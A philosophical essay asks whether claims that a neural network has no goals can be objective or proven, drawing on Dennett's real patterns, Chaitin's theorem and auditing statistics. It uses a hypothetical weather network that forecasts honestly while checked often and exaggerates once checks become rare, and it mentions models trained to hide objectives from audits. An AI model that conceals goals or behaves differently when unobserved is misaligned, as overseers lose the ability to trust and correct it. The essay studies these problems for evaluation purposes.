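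This answer is reasonable for people and animals, but less so for neural networks. Physicists have examined many magnets, but nobody has yet established which inner workings go with which behaviour in networks. Dennett also held that, in the actual world, only an intelligent agent could pass as a person in conversation. Language models now converse fluently for hours, and the dispute is about whether they are agents.

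Smaller tables do exist. Chess programs use endgame tables that give the result, with best play, of every position with seven pieces or fewer. A program that picks its moves from such a table does no planning during the game, but a strong player can still predict much of its play by assuming that its goal is checkmate. Without that assumption, they would need the table itself, which takes up terabytes. The calculation that produced the table is much shorter, but it works backwards from checkmate, so it counts as goal-based. The program therefore has a goal by the predictive test.

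Dennett's second reply, which covers this case, is that looking up an answer can be part of an intelligent act. Navigators go to sea with their hardest calculations already done and printed in a book. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake composing witty replies to remarks people might make, the jokes would still have been his. Someone has to do the work, but it makes little difference when they do it. On this view, a network that reacts without searching ahead could still have a goal, because training did the work in advance.

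But it is unclear whether the goal belongs to the endgame program or its makers. If Block's machine makes a clever pun, Block credits the programmer who thought of it. Dennett accepts that inspecting such a machine might leave us unsure who the intelligent agent was. A change in the rules would help settle whose goal it is. If stalemate began to count as a win, the endgame program would still avoid stalemate when it was ahead, while its makers would calculate a new table. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, the goal would therefore belong to the program and its makers together, as it did for the thermostat and its designers.

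### What rich behaviour shows about the inside

Dennett also argues that predictability is a harder criterion to meet than it looks, because a system can't be predictable in enough different ways without a suitable internal structure. Dennett's expanded thermostat, for example, would register a change in its surroundings, and its internal state would change to match.

According to Dennett, when abilities are added in this way, handling ten per cent more inputs or recognising ten per cent more words tends to require machinery many times more complicated. The brain is finite, compact and fast, so it must have some efficient way of representing the world that it can extend to new cases.

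The same reasoning applies to a language model. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits. By Block's figures there are 10¹⁵ possible opening sentences, so the model has only about one bit for every sixty of them. It could not store a reply to each opening sentence, let alone to each conversation. If it answers nearly all opening sentences sensibly, it must use the same procedures for many of them.

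That rules out a giant table, but it doesn't establish that the model has a goal. A pocket calculator can add any two ten-digit numbers. There are about 10²⁰ such sums, far more than it could store, so it must also use a general procedure. Yet we can predict every answer by assuming it gives the correct sum, without attributing a goal to it. Dennett's argument shows that behaviour as varied as a person's needs a general and flexible mechanism, but it leaves open whether that mechanism pursues anything.

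### A body controlled from outside

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain, whose movements are controlled by radio from a distant computer. Like Block's table, but located outside the body, the computer stores instructions for what a typical person would do after any possible history of stimulation. An observer would predict the body's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it as successfully as they would predict anyone else's.

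Dennett once conceded that some startling discoveries could upset our beliefs about who is a believer, such as finding out that some people were "organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians". Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, asks why this discovery should matter if being a believer only means being predictable, since the puppets would be as predictable as before. He concludes that the beliefs we care about, at least when we hold people responsible, are not just aids to prediction.

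A defender of the predictive test can partly answer this by pointing out that learning about the Martians can improve our predictions. If a puppet seems devoted to its family but the Martians want it to steal a document, we can predict the theft from the Martians' desires but not from the puppet's apparent devotion. The discovery would matter because a different agent's goal predicts the behaviour better. This answer doesn't work for Peacocke's body, because the stored instructions have no plans of their own. There, the defender has to say that the body and the computer together have the goals. That isn't so strange, since a delivery robot may have all its weights in a distant data centre, and nobody would conclude from this alone that it has no destination.

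### Goals that predict nothing

In the opposite case, a system has a goal that its behaviour doesn't show. Suppose someone disconnects the chess network's output, so the screen stays blank whatever the position. We can then predict the screen perfectly without assuming that the network wants to win. But the network still ranks moves as before, and will play well once someone reconnects it.

Paralysed people raise the same difficulty for any theory that defines mental states by behaviour. Dennett doesn't regard the skin as an important boundary, so activity inside the head can count as behaviour too. If scientists could read a shopping list in someone's brain, it would be the same kind of evidence as a list on paper. We can read a network's internal activity, so we could try to predict how the disconnected network ranks the moves and find that assuming it has the goal improves our predictions.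 But this counts internal activity as output, and a goal may help to predict some internal activity in a network that never acts on that goal.

Dennett also thought it extremely unlikely that we would ever meet a system with the same inner workings as a believer but none of the behaviour. The equivalent is easy to make with neural networks, because anyone with the weights can copy them and leave the copy's output unconnected.

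An agent that never has a choice is an easier case. If a chess network receives only positions with one legal move, we can predict every move from the rules, and attributing a goal to it doesn't help. Dennett can still say that the network has a goal, because the goal would help to predict its moves if it had a choice. Similarly, a magnet in an empty drawer is still a magnet because it would attract iron if there were any. We can check whether the goal would help by giving the network other positions. But then the judgment no longer rests only on what the network has done, and someone has to decide which other inputs count.

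The hardest case is an agent whose best course is to behave exactly like a system with no goals. Suppose the weather network wants to sell umbrellas. It expects its developers to stop checking its forecasts one day, after which it could sell 10,000 extra umbrellas by exaggerating the chance of rain. If it exaggerates today, it will sell 100 extra, but if the developers check today's forecast they will replace it, and it will lose the later sales. Exaggerating today is worthwhile only if the chance of a check is below

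100 / 10,000 = 1%.

Suppose a network that forecasts rain has the goal of selling umbrellas, but forecasts honestly as long as its developers check one forecast in fifty. The description "it outputs the probability of rain" then predicts everything the network does, and adding the goal doesn't improve the predictions. By the predictive test, the network has no goals. But if the developers announce that they will check one forecast in five hundred, and the network's inputs include the announcement, it will start to exaggerate the chance of rain. Only someone who knew about the goal could have predicted this change.

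Block notes an asymmetry that further weakens a no-goals claim. It is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent, but an intelligent system can easily pretend to be stupid, perhaps because it believes that acting intelligently is not in its interest. Similarly, a network that skilfully pursues an outcome in many different circumstances is unlikely to be doing so by accident, but one that shows no sign of a goal may be hiding it, as the models in the hidden-objective audits had learned to do.

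### What it costs to ask what a system would do

Block describes how someone who defines intelligence by behaviour could try to handle such cases by replacing dispositions with capacities. A disposition is roughly a list of statements of the form "given this input, the system produces that output". A capacity adds a condition about the system's internal state, so the statements become "given this input and that internal state, the system would produce that output". A paralysed person would answer if their nerves worked, and someone feigning stupidity would answer well if they wanted to. Block warns that this may concede too much, because the definition is no longer only about behaviour.

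The concession creates a further problem for networks. If we may change anything inside a network, then every network has every goal, because it would pursue any goal given the right weights. Allowing only small changes doesn't solve this. Suppose the chess network gives each move a score and plays the move with the highest. Changing one plus sign to a minus would make it play the move with the lowest score, but this doesn't show that the original network had the goal of losing. We need to distinguish the parts that are obstacles to the network's goal, such as a disconnected output, from the parts that determine what the goal is, and the definition of predictive gain gives us no way to do that.

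Only the umbrella network's beliefs about the checks need to change, not its weights. This suggests that Dennett can keep the predictive test and still accept a hidden goal, provided the goal would help to predict the network's behaviour in some circumstances that could arise, including ones in which its beliefs are different. He would have to deny a goal that could never make any difference to the network's behaviour.

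Dennett accepts a similar consequence for beliefs. He imagines two people, Tweedledum and Tweedledee, who would laugh at all the same jokes, though their brains process jokes somewhat differently. Dennett says that if the difference could never show in their behaviour, it gives us no reason to attribute different beliefs to them. Denying a goal that could never affect anything seems a minor drawback. The larger drawback is that, in practice, a developer may be unable to convince a suspicious network that nobody is checking.

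### Goals as structures inside

A realist about goals would say that the umbrella network wanted to sell umbrellas all along, because of something inside it. Fodor thought of beliefs this way, and held that they had to match structures in the brain. As Dennett describes Fodor's view, behaviour is less tidy than those structures only because errors and distractions interfere, just as random noise partly hid the bars in Dennett's frames.

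Dennett gives what he considers the best argument that the brain may contain something like sentences. The brain handles an almost unlimited range of situations with limited machinery, and language is the only system we know of that can represent so much with so few parts. Dennett thought some loose version of this idea would probably prove correct, but he didn't think it had to be. Trained networks also handle a vast range of sentences with limited machinery, and nobody built a store of sentence-like beliefs into them. Researchers can investigate whether training produces one.

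Dennett answers that orderly behaviour can come from many small causes, with nothing inside that matches the order. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, but no part of the bird represents those principles. Evolution kept the wings that worked, and training a network on rewards similarly keeps whatever raises the score. Suppose ten thousand small adjustments in a chess network each make good moves slightly more likely, and no part of it represents checkmate. We could still predict its play better by assuming that it wants to win than by using any manageable description of the adjustments. Dennett would say that the network has this goal, while Fodor would say that it behaves as if it did.

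Stich is also a realist, but he rejects a different part of Dennett's theory, its reliance on ideal rationality. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, Dennett's method seems to require that he has an odd belief about coins or wants to cheat. Stich says our first thought is that the boy is bad at sums. Dennett sometimes suggests describing people as imperfectly rational in specified ways. Stich thinks this is better but still depends too much on an ideal that nobody has spelled out. It is unclear, for example, whether a frog should believe that there is a fly to its right or only that there is food.

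Stich argues that we understand others by comparing them with ourselves. We can make sense of familiar mistakes because we make them too, but we struggle to say what someone believes if their reasoning is very unlike ours. So if attributing human-like beliefs and goals to a network doesn't help us predict it, the network may have no goals, or it may have goals but make mistakes too unfamiliar for us to allow for.

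Fodor and Lepore's *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* argues that predicting from beliefs and desires requires only reliable connections, not rationality. If a chess player always falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, we can predict the next blunder without knowing what is wrong with the player's planning. This objection only slightly weakens the case for predictive gain, because a goal-based description can include "but it overlooks knight forks" with only a few more bits.

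Their other example is less convincing as a case of predicting from a goal. They expect tomorrow's newspaper because the newsboy reliably intends to deliver it, though they have never asked about his motives. But we could make the same prediction just from knowing that the paper comes every morning. Knowing his intention helps when something changes, such as when a flood closes the usual road and we expect him to take another.

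For a realist, "this network has no goals" means that no state inside it represents an outcome and leads it to choose outputs because they would bring that outcome about. A system can fail this test and pass the predictive one, or the reverse:

| System | Does a goal help predict it? | Does something inside represent the goal and guide its choices? |
|---|---|---|
| The program that plays from an endgame table | Yes | No |
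| The imaginary chess network with ten thousand small adjustments | Yes | No |
| The Sokoban network that extends paths back from the targets | Yes | Probably |
| The circuit that closes Python brackets | No | No |
| The umbrella network, while its developers check often | No | Yes |

The difference matters most for the umbrella network. A developer who had tested it only under frequent checks could correctly report that no goal helped predict its forecasts. But if a realist found the wish to sell umbrellas in the network's internal activity, they would know to keep checking it.

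But the realist has to show that some of the network's activity is a wish to sell umbrellas and not a record of how wet the week has been. Dennett holds that an internal feature can represent something only because of its role in regulating behaviour. If so, researchers would have to alter the activity and see whether the forecasts changed. They might find no change while the network expected frequent checks, because it would then forecast honestly with or without the wish, so they would also have to change what it believed about the checks.

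## Can anyone show that no goal would help?

A claim that a network has no goals can be true even if nobody can show it. A developer who looks for a wish to sell umbrellas in the weather network and doesn't find one may have missed it. Someone can show that a network's behaviour has a pattern by writing down one description that is shorter than the full record. Showing that it has no pattern is harder, because they have to rule out every shorter description, including those nobody has thought of.

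In *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, Chaitin (1974) recalls meeting this difficulty in a programming course at Columbia University in the early 1960s, where the students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. Sometimes nobody could see how to improve on the best one. But to be sure, for example, that printing the prime numbers took at least 28 instructions, they would have needed to prove that no shorter program could do it, and they had no idea how to start.

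### Chaitin's theorem

The complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For most strings, that program is not much shorter than the string itself. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2^(*n* − *k*) programs shorter than *n* − *k* bits, so those programs can print less than a 2^(−*k*) share of the strings. For example, if someone tosses a coin to make each of a million dots in a frame black or white, the chance that any program more than 20 bits shorter than the frame can print it is under one in a million.

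Yet nobody can prove that this particular frame needs such a long description. Chaitin's theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so precise that a computer can check every proof. The argument goes as follows:

1. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in the system, shortest first, and checks each one.
2. Make it stop at the first proof that some particular string has a complexity of more than a million bits, and print that string.
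3. Suppose these instructions take 100,000 bits. Writing the number one million takes another 20, so the whole program is 100,020 bits long.
4. If the program ever stopped, 100,020 bits would have printed a string that supposedly needs more than a million. The system could verify this by following the program step by step, so it would prove two contradictory statements.

A consistent system therefore contains no such proof, and the program runs for ever. The argument works for any number larger than the length of the program, so in this example the system cannot prove that any specific string needs much more than 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. *Surprises in Logic* (Baez, 2016) calls the real limit "surprisingly low".

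Chaitin takes the limit to reflect how much information the axioms contain, which suggests that stronger axioms would raise it. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, shows that the limit instead depends on how we number the programs. For any sound formal system, however strong, some numbering puts the limit at zero. That numbering assigns 0 to the program that searches for proofs that some string has a complexity above zero. Adding the right axioms can still help with particular strings, but Chaitin proves that a system able to identify every string below a given complexity needs either extremely long proofs or an extremely large number of axioms.

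Dennett's criterion for patterns rests on Chaitin's definition of randomness, so if we put no limits on the predictor, the absence of a pattern can be true but impossible to prove. We may still have excellent reasons to believe it. Someone who watched the coin tosses that produced the million dots can be almost certain that the dots have no pattern, because they know how the dots were made. Studying the dots alone would not justify that confidence, since dots from a computer's random number generator do have a pattern but would look the same.

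Chaitin's theorem is about all programs, but it also applies to a no-goals claim, which is only about descriptions that use goals, if we allow any goal, including Armstrong and Mindermann's goal of doing exactly what the system does. Suppose the instructions that turn a policy into such a goal take 1,000 bits. A proof that every goal-based description of the chess network's moves needs more than 150,000 bits would then also prove that every program for those moves needs more than 149,000 bits. That is above the limit, so the theorem rules out such a proof. If we exclude goals about the network's own outputs, this conversion no longer works, and the theorem may not rule out a proof.

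### Claims that a network has goals

If the baseline is fixed, people who say that a network has goals have an easier task than people who deny it, because they only have to produce one goal that works. In the chess example, "it wants to win" reduced the total for 1,000 moves from 4,907 bits to 2,785. This shows that the goal predicts the moves better than treating every legal move as equally likely, and no later discovery can change that result.

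But the no-goals claim compares goals with the cheapest mechanistic description, and the 500-bit rule about the network's habits had a total of only 2,085 bits. Before anyone found that rule, a person who wanted to prove that the goal was needed would have had to show that no such rule existed. When we write the two claims out, they have the same form:

- The network has goals if some goal-based description beats every mechanistic one by more than the margin.
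- The network has no goals if there is some mechanistic description that no goal-based one beats by more than the margin.

| Claim | What someone has to produce | What someone has to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A goal beats a fixed baseline | One goal | Nothing |
| No goal beats a fixed baseline | Nothing | Every goal that does better |
| A goal beats every mechanistic description | One goal | Every mechanistic description that does as well |
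| No goal beats the best mechanistic description | One mechanistic description | Every goal that does better |

New descriptions of a system have changed verdicts about whether it has goals, in both directions. Gao and colleagues found a circuit that made it unnecessary to posit a goal of closing Python brackets. Orseau and colleagues reversed a verdict of "device" by allowing agents to change goals partway through.

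### When a mechanism leaves no room for a goal

A no-goals claim can be proved without examining any goals. No description can be shorter than zero bits or leave less than zero surprise, so a goal can never save more than the total for the mechanistic description it competes with, which is that description's length plus the surprise it leaves. Suppose it takes 100 bits to state that a spam filter blocks every message containing "lottery", and this rule correctly predicts what the filter does with 10,000 messages. Then no goal could save more than 100 bits, or 0.01 bits per message. Chaitin's theorem doesn't rule out this proof, because the proof doesn't have to show that anything needs a long description. The rule about the chess network's habits has a total of 2,085 bits, so the limit on what a goal could save is much higher there.

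If a network chooses partly at random, a goal can improve predictions less, because no description can predict the random part. Suppose a policy like those MacDermott and colleagues tested has four possible moves, and picks one at random 90% of the time and the best one otherwise. It makes the best move with probability 32.5% and each of the others with probability 22.5%. Even someone who knew these probabilities exactly would predict its moves only about 0.02 bits per move better than someone who treated all four as equally likely. No goal, including one nobody has thought of, can improve predictions by more than that on average.

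Looking for a short, nearly complete account of a network's mechanism may therefore be a better way to show that the network has no goals than testing more goals. Such accounts exist for only a few small networks and tasks. A copy of the weights is also complete, but it is far too long to rule out a useful goal in this way.

### What limits make possible

Without a time limit, we can't find the best description by running every short program, because some programs never finish and no general method can identify them all. If we set a time limit and use finite lists of goals and mechanistic descriptions, we can check a claim that the network has no goals by calculating every total and comparing the lowest ones.

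Whether this is practical depends on how long the lists are. Suppose it takes a tenth of a second to compute what a goal predicts in one chess position. Testing a million goals on 10,000 positions would take one computer about 32 years, or a thousand computers 12 days. But there are about 3 × 10⁶⁰ possible descriptions of up to 200 bits, and testing them all would take about 10³⁵ years even at a billion billion per second. A developer can therefore show that none of a million listed goals helps, but can't show the same for every goal that can be described in 200 bits or fewer.

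Arghal and colleagues list strong assumptions under which experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal. The observer sees everything relevant and can design new environments for the agent, and the agent pursues its goal perfectly in all of them. These assumptions are of little use for showing that a network has no goals, because they presuppose that it has one.

### What an unsuccessful search shows

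Researchers usually search for a good goal instead of testing every possible one. When MacDermott and colleagues do not know the utility function, their program starts with a random one and repeatedly adjusts it in whatever direction improves the predictions. The program may stop at a utility function that no small adjustment improves, even if a different one would predict better.

The result is therefore only a lower bound on how well the best goal predicts. If the search finds nothing above 0.1 nats, the best goal might still score 30. A developer who claims that a network has no goals needs an upper bound, which this kind of search can't provide. In large environments, the program would also have to estimate the scores from samples, which makes even the lower bound approximate.

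An unsuccessful search can still be evidence that there is nothing to find. Despite a long search, no one has found a simple way to separate people's preferences from their biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as a sign, though not proof, that there may not be one. Such evidence is stronger the more often the search succeeds when there is something to find, which researchers can measure by planting goals in networks.

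For example, the AI agent in Sheshadri and colleagues' audits found a hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a new model has a hidden behaviour of the same kind, and the agent would never report one that wasn't there. If the agent finds nothing, the probability falls only to

0.5 × 0.645 / (0.5 × 0.645 + 0.5) = 39%.

With the agent's most successful tool, which found the behaviour 58% of the time, it would fall to 30%. A real hidden goal might also be harder to find than the planted ones, and then we would learn even less from the search.

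### The rule of three

Testing a sample of inputs can give an upper bound, but on how often something happens, not on how well the best goal predicts. Suppose a developer tests whether the network that checks a chatbot's replies ever approves a threat. If it does so at a rate *p*, the probability of seeing no such mistake in *n* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For large *n*, this is about 5% when *p* = 3/*n*. So if no mistake occurs in *n* tests, we can say with 95% confidence that the mistake rate is below about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no mistakes. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

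If the network makes no mistake on 10,000 threats, for example, its error rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. That still allows up to 300 approvals per million threats. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need three million tests without a mistake.

The tests also have to be independent. If the 10,000 threats are 100 threats in 100 wordings each, the network may respond the same way to every wording of a threat. The developer then has closer to 100 tests than 10,000, and the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

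The rule applies only to events that someone can recognise in a single test. If 56% of a network's choices serve a goal, instead of 50%, no single choice reveals that goal. To detect the preference, the developer must already have the goal in mind and compare averages over many choices.

The bound holds only for the input distribution from which the developer drew the tests. A large sample can miss a goal that matters only on rare inputs, and a sample of any size can miss a goal that depends on being unobserved. For example, a million honest forecasts made under frequent checks put no bound on how often the weather network would exaggerate if checks became rare.

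## Is "this network has no goals" an objective claim?

Someone who denies that the claim is objective can argue as follows:

1. The verdict on a single network can change with the predictor, the baseline, the inputs and the goals considered.
2. Nothing in the network picks out one predictor, baseline, set of inputs or list of goals as the right one.
3. So no fact about the network alone settles whether it has goals.

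The chess network supports the first premise. Assuming that it wants to win improves a strong player's predictions by 2.3 bits a move, but doesn't help someone who can run a copy of the network. The second premise also looks right, since a list of weights contains no information about who will try to predict the outputs.

Even so, "this network has no goals" could be incomplete until someone names the predictor, the baseline and the rest, and objective after that. Similarly, salt dissolves in water but not in oil. Nothing in a grain of salt makes water the right liquid to try, but it is still a fact about salt that it dissolves in water. The claim about the network would be subjective only if the answer still depended on someone's opinion once all of these choices were fixed.

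### A free choice with objective results

Dennett describes two views of belief that people usually treat as the only options. On the first, whether someone has a belief is an internal fact that observers can guess at, like whether they have a virus. On the second, the answer depends on what one is interested in, as it does with whether someone has style or talent. Dennett combines the two views, holding that beliefs are objective but that people can detect them only by using the intentional stance and confirm them only by seeing how well that stance works.

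He would find it intolerable if something counted as a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one, so he insists that people can choose whether to take the stance but not how well it works. Someone can refuse to assume that the chess network wants to win, but that assumption would still have predicted just as many of its moves.

This makes the result independent of opinion, but it still depends on who is predicting. The goal helps the strong player but not the person with the copy, and both are objective facts. Dennett could avoid these opposite verdicts by comparing every description with the bit map, which is the same for everyone. But then the lectern would again count as wanting to stay put. He excluded that by asking what people could already predict, which varies from one person to another.

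His 1991 paper contains the same tension. It describes patterns as having a "loose but unbreakable link to observers", because a pattern is by definition something that someone could recognise. Yet it also counts a pattern as real whether or not anyone can find the description. The two statements are consistent if "someone" means any possible observer. In that case, a network may have goals even if no actual person can find them.

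Dennett also accepts that some questions about beliefs have no answer. When people deceive themselves, applying the intentional stance yields no stable answer about what they believe, and he denies that there is a hidden fact of the matter. He compares such people to a partly melted amplifier, for which nobody could draw a wiring diagram. But he holds that there are objective facts about when and why a question has no answer. A chatbot that expresses opposite wishes from one conversation to the next might be such a case. It would then be more accurate to say that it has no settled goal than that it has no goals, because its wishes might still help to predict what it does in each conversation.

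### Two patterns in one network

Brown and Jones, who made money from different patterns in the same dots, appear again in Dennett's paper as rival interpreters of a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires agree about most of what she will do, but differ on some choices, from whether she will order steak or lobster to whether she will take her own life. When they bet on these choices, each man wins some of the bets and treats his losses as noise. Dennett says that if both accounts remain equally short and successful, no deeper fact determines which beliefs are really hers, and the observer can choose either account.

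The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, on which 32 and 0 are the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the problem, because Brown and Jones sometimes make different predictions.

Both men attribute desires to Ella. Now suppose that Brown predicts a neural network's behavior from a goal, while Jones predicts it from a rule about the network's habits that mentions no goals. Their descriptions are equally long and equally successful.

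If the goal and the rule always give the same predictions, Davidson's comparison fits. Adding the goal to the rule doesn't improve the predictions, so the network has no goals by the predictive test. But adding the rule to the goal doesn't improve them either, so one could equally say that the network has no habits. Both results are objective. The equal predictions count against goals only because the test uses the mechanistic description as its baseline.

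If they sometimes disagree, the goal does add something. Suppose that the network chooses between two options. Brown and Jones agree about 80% of its choices, and are then right 95% of the time. On the other 20%, each is right half the time, and nobody can tell in advance which of them it will be. Each man is right 86% of the time overall, which leaves 0.58 bits of surprise per choice. Someone who consults both can be confident when they agree and undecided when they don't, which leaves

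0.8 × 0.29 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.43 bits.

Adding the goal to Jones's rule therefore saves about 0.15 bits per choice. If the goal takes 200 bits to state, it saves more than that after about 1,300 choices, and the network then has a goal even by Jones's standards. Adding one person's rule to another's saves bits in this way whenever both rules predict a choice between two options equally well, both beat chance, and they sometimes disagree. Each person can learn from the other's rule when to be less sure, but not how to correct his own mistakes.

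So with this kind of rivalry, whether the network has a goal remains open only for predictors who lack the resources to use both patterns. For everyone else, the goal and the habits are both real. Andersen (2024) similarly argues in *Pattern Ontologies At Work* that one can be a realist about patterns and still accept many of them.

### Does the need for a frame make the answer arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues argue that measuring a system's agency requires first making four decisions: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what makes it the source of its own actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. They call each set of decisions a reference frame and regard the choice of frame as arbitrary. For example, a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. A fixed policy is adaptive if any change of output counts as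 adapting, but not if adapting means responding differently to the same situation.

These examples show that someone has to choose, but not that every choice is equally good or that the choice always matters. In one example, a network's random number generator could be inside or outside the boundary. Suppose the chess network uses one to pick among the six good moves. If the generator is outside, its numbers are inputs, and a person with those inputs and a copy of the network can predict every move. If it is inside, a person with the copy is left with 2.6 bits of surprise a move. In both cases, the strong player saves 2.3 bits a move by assuming the goal, because the player can't use the numbers without the weights. Moving the boundary therefore changes how well the person with the copy can predict the network, but not how much assuming the goal helps the strong player.

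Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave an exact definition of frames and a proof to later work. They also suggest that people could choose frames by how well they predict. That would make the choice less arbitrary than their main claim implies, but someone would still have to decide whose predictions count.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a system fits the model researchers use to study it. They base this partly on the example of a mouse in a maze with no cheese, but that example shows only that an empty maze is a bad place to test for the goal of finding cheese.

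They also ask what exactly the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese with olives, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour may never show which. This is a serious problem for naming a system's goal, but it matters less for the claim that a system has no goals, because that claim is false if any of these goals improves predictions enough.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks of sorting points into two classes. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task the network had learned. Neither this classifier nor a more flexible one did better than chance. They infer that weights do not encode goals directly, since very different weights can serve the same goal. They acknowledge, however, that their classifiers may have been unsuited to the job.

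The result does not show that goals are subjective. If networks trained on the two tasks sort points differently, anyone can tell them apart by running them, so there is an objective difference that the classifiers missed. If they sort all points the same way, there is no difference in behaviour for a goal to predict. Differences in behaviour are also easy to miss in raw weights, because many lists of weights produce the same outputs. Reordering ten units in a layer, along with their connections, gives about 3.6 million such lists. The experiment is therefore evidence against using a simple classifier to read goals from raw weights, but the predictive test does not require reading them that way.

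Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to people using these measures as tools, provided that they state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

### Removing the observer

In a 2007 book, the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to keep Dennett's real patterns without tying them to any particular observer. McAllister (2026) quotes their definition in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*. It has two conditions. First, a real pattern must support predictions about cases that nobody has observed. Second, it must describe at least one thing with less computation than the bit map needs, and no physically possible device could predict that thing from a real pattern that needs even less computation. Ladyman explains in *Patterns All The Way Up* that the definition refers to possible perspectives because the people who use a theory are part of the universe and cannot include a complete description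 of themselves in the theory.

A laptop running a copy of the chess network is a physically possible device, and computing the network's next move with it may take much less work than finding good moves by searching ahead. The goal may therefore be unnecessary for predicting that move. But the goal only has to be the way that takes the least computation to predict at least one thing, which could be how well other chess networks will play after training.

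The definition therefore makes it easy for a network to count as having goals and hard for a claim that it has none to be true. Such a claim is also almost impossible to check, because the possible devices include one that already contains the secret key to the network's encrypted moves. Under this definition, the no-goals claim has the same truth value for everyone, but nobody could find out what it is.

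McAllister objects that the definition relies on current physics to say which devices are possible, although patterns in data are supposed to be our evidence for physics. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, asks how two supporters of real patterns could settle a disagreement about the exact criterion. Examining the network would not settle it.

McAllister concludes that all patterns are equally real, because any set of data equals any chosen pattern plus a remainder. Measurements of sea level contain a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator, broad hills and valleys that put the sea around Iceland 150 metres above the sea around Sri Lanka, and a difference of 20 centimetres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. Someone studying one of these patterns can treat the others as noise. A rule that only patterns with less than 10% noise are real would be a convention,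 and McAllister denies that we can learn what exists from a convention.

By this reasoning, the chess network's moves contain a wish to occupy the black squares, mixed with a great deal of noise, and every network has every goal. But assuming that the network wants to win saves 2.3 bits a move, while assuming that it wants to occupy the black squares saves none if it moves to them no more often than expected by chance. McAllister is right that any threshold for how many bits an assumption must save to count as a goal is a convention. The number of bits saved does not depend on that threshold, just as a person's height does not depend on where we set the threshold for calling someone tall.

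The philosopher Tyler Millhouse proposed in *Really Real Patterns* (2021) that some patterns are more real than others. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of his view, the more complex the interpretation people need to find a pattern, the less real the pattern is likely to be. Counting bits gives a simple version of this idea. Suppose the chess network prints its moves as code numbers. A table that translates 2,000 numbers into moves takes about 22,000 bits. If the goal saves 2.3 bits a move, the total saving exceeds the size of the table after about 9,500 moves.

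Suppose a second network picks evenly among all 30 legal moves. Someone who wanted to claim that it was trying to win could translate its numbers differently each time, so that they always represented good moves. Since only one legal move in five is good, they would have to choose among at least five translations for every move, and specifying that choice takes at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits. Assuming the goal saves only log₂ 5 bits per move, so this interpretation never shortens the description.

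In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that agency depends on a frame, because agency would then belong to the perspective and not to the system. They look instead for an internal feature that every agent must have. Such a feature would be especially useful for negative claims, because researchers could show that a network without it is not an agent, without testing any goals.

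They sort systems into three classes. Class I systems react to their current input and have no memory. Class II systems have memory but always apply the same rule. Class III systems change their own rule in response to what they have done. If *T* is the rule that turns inputs into outputs, and *R* is the output, a Class III system updates its rule after each step:

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ).

Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, and that being in Class III is not enough to make a system an agent.

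Kagan and colleagues' condition does not identify goals in the predictive sense. A chess network with fixed weights and no memory of earlier moves is not in Class III, but assuming that it wants to win can still be the best way to predict its moves. They would reply that behaviour can mislead us about agency, so they are asking about a different property.

Their condition also leaves choices to the observer, because a system's class depends on what one counts as its memory and what one counts as its rule. The update rule *G* never changes, so we can redescribe any Class III system as a Class II system that keeps *T* in its memory. Kagan and colleagues use this reasoning to put the memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past, in Class II, because its governing equations are fixed. But they put recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the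 next, in Class III, even though a trained network's weights are usually fixed too. They also put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, though these are usually two names for the same device.

### Stating the parameters

Nobody has found a way to avoid these choices, so a developer can include them in the claim. For the weather network, the claim might describe a predictor who already uses the rule "it outputs the probability of rain" and has one minute of computing time per forecast. It would then state that none of a thousand listed goals saves this predictor more than 0.01 bits per forecast on last year's measurements. People would get the same answer whether they trust the network or fear it. With everything else fixed, only a difference in the network's forecasts could change the answer, so the claim is about the network even though it mentions a predictor.

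Velocity is also both relative and objective. A passenger in a train can be still relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. We can convert one velocity into the other by adding the speed of the train, but no formula converts how much a goal helps a strong chess player predict a network into how much it helps a beginner. We have to test this separately for each predictor, as we have to test whether salt dissolves in each liquid.

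People can state their parameters and still choose convenient ones. A driver caught speeding could truthfully report a low speed relative to the car in front. Similarly, a developer could test only harmless questions, or leave the most worrying goals off the list, and then make a true and objective claim that nobody should find reassuring.

Some choices suit the purpose of the claim better than others. Ladyman cites the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who called a body a particle if the distances between its parts do not matter for the investigation. A planet can therefore be a particle for some purposes, but classical mechanics does not work for electrons whatever the purpose. If a developer wants to reassure the users of a chatbot, the relevant inputs are whatever those users might type, the relevant goals include any that could harm them, and the relevant predictors are the people who will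 have to oversee the chatbot. The baseline should be the best mechanistic description they could use, whether or not anyone has found it. The margin depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, which is a value judgement.

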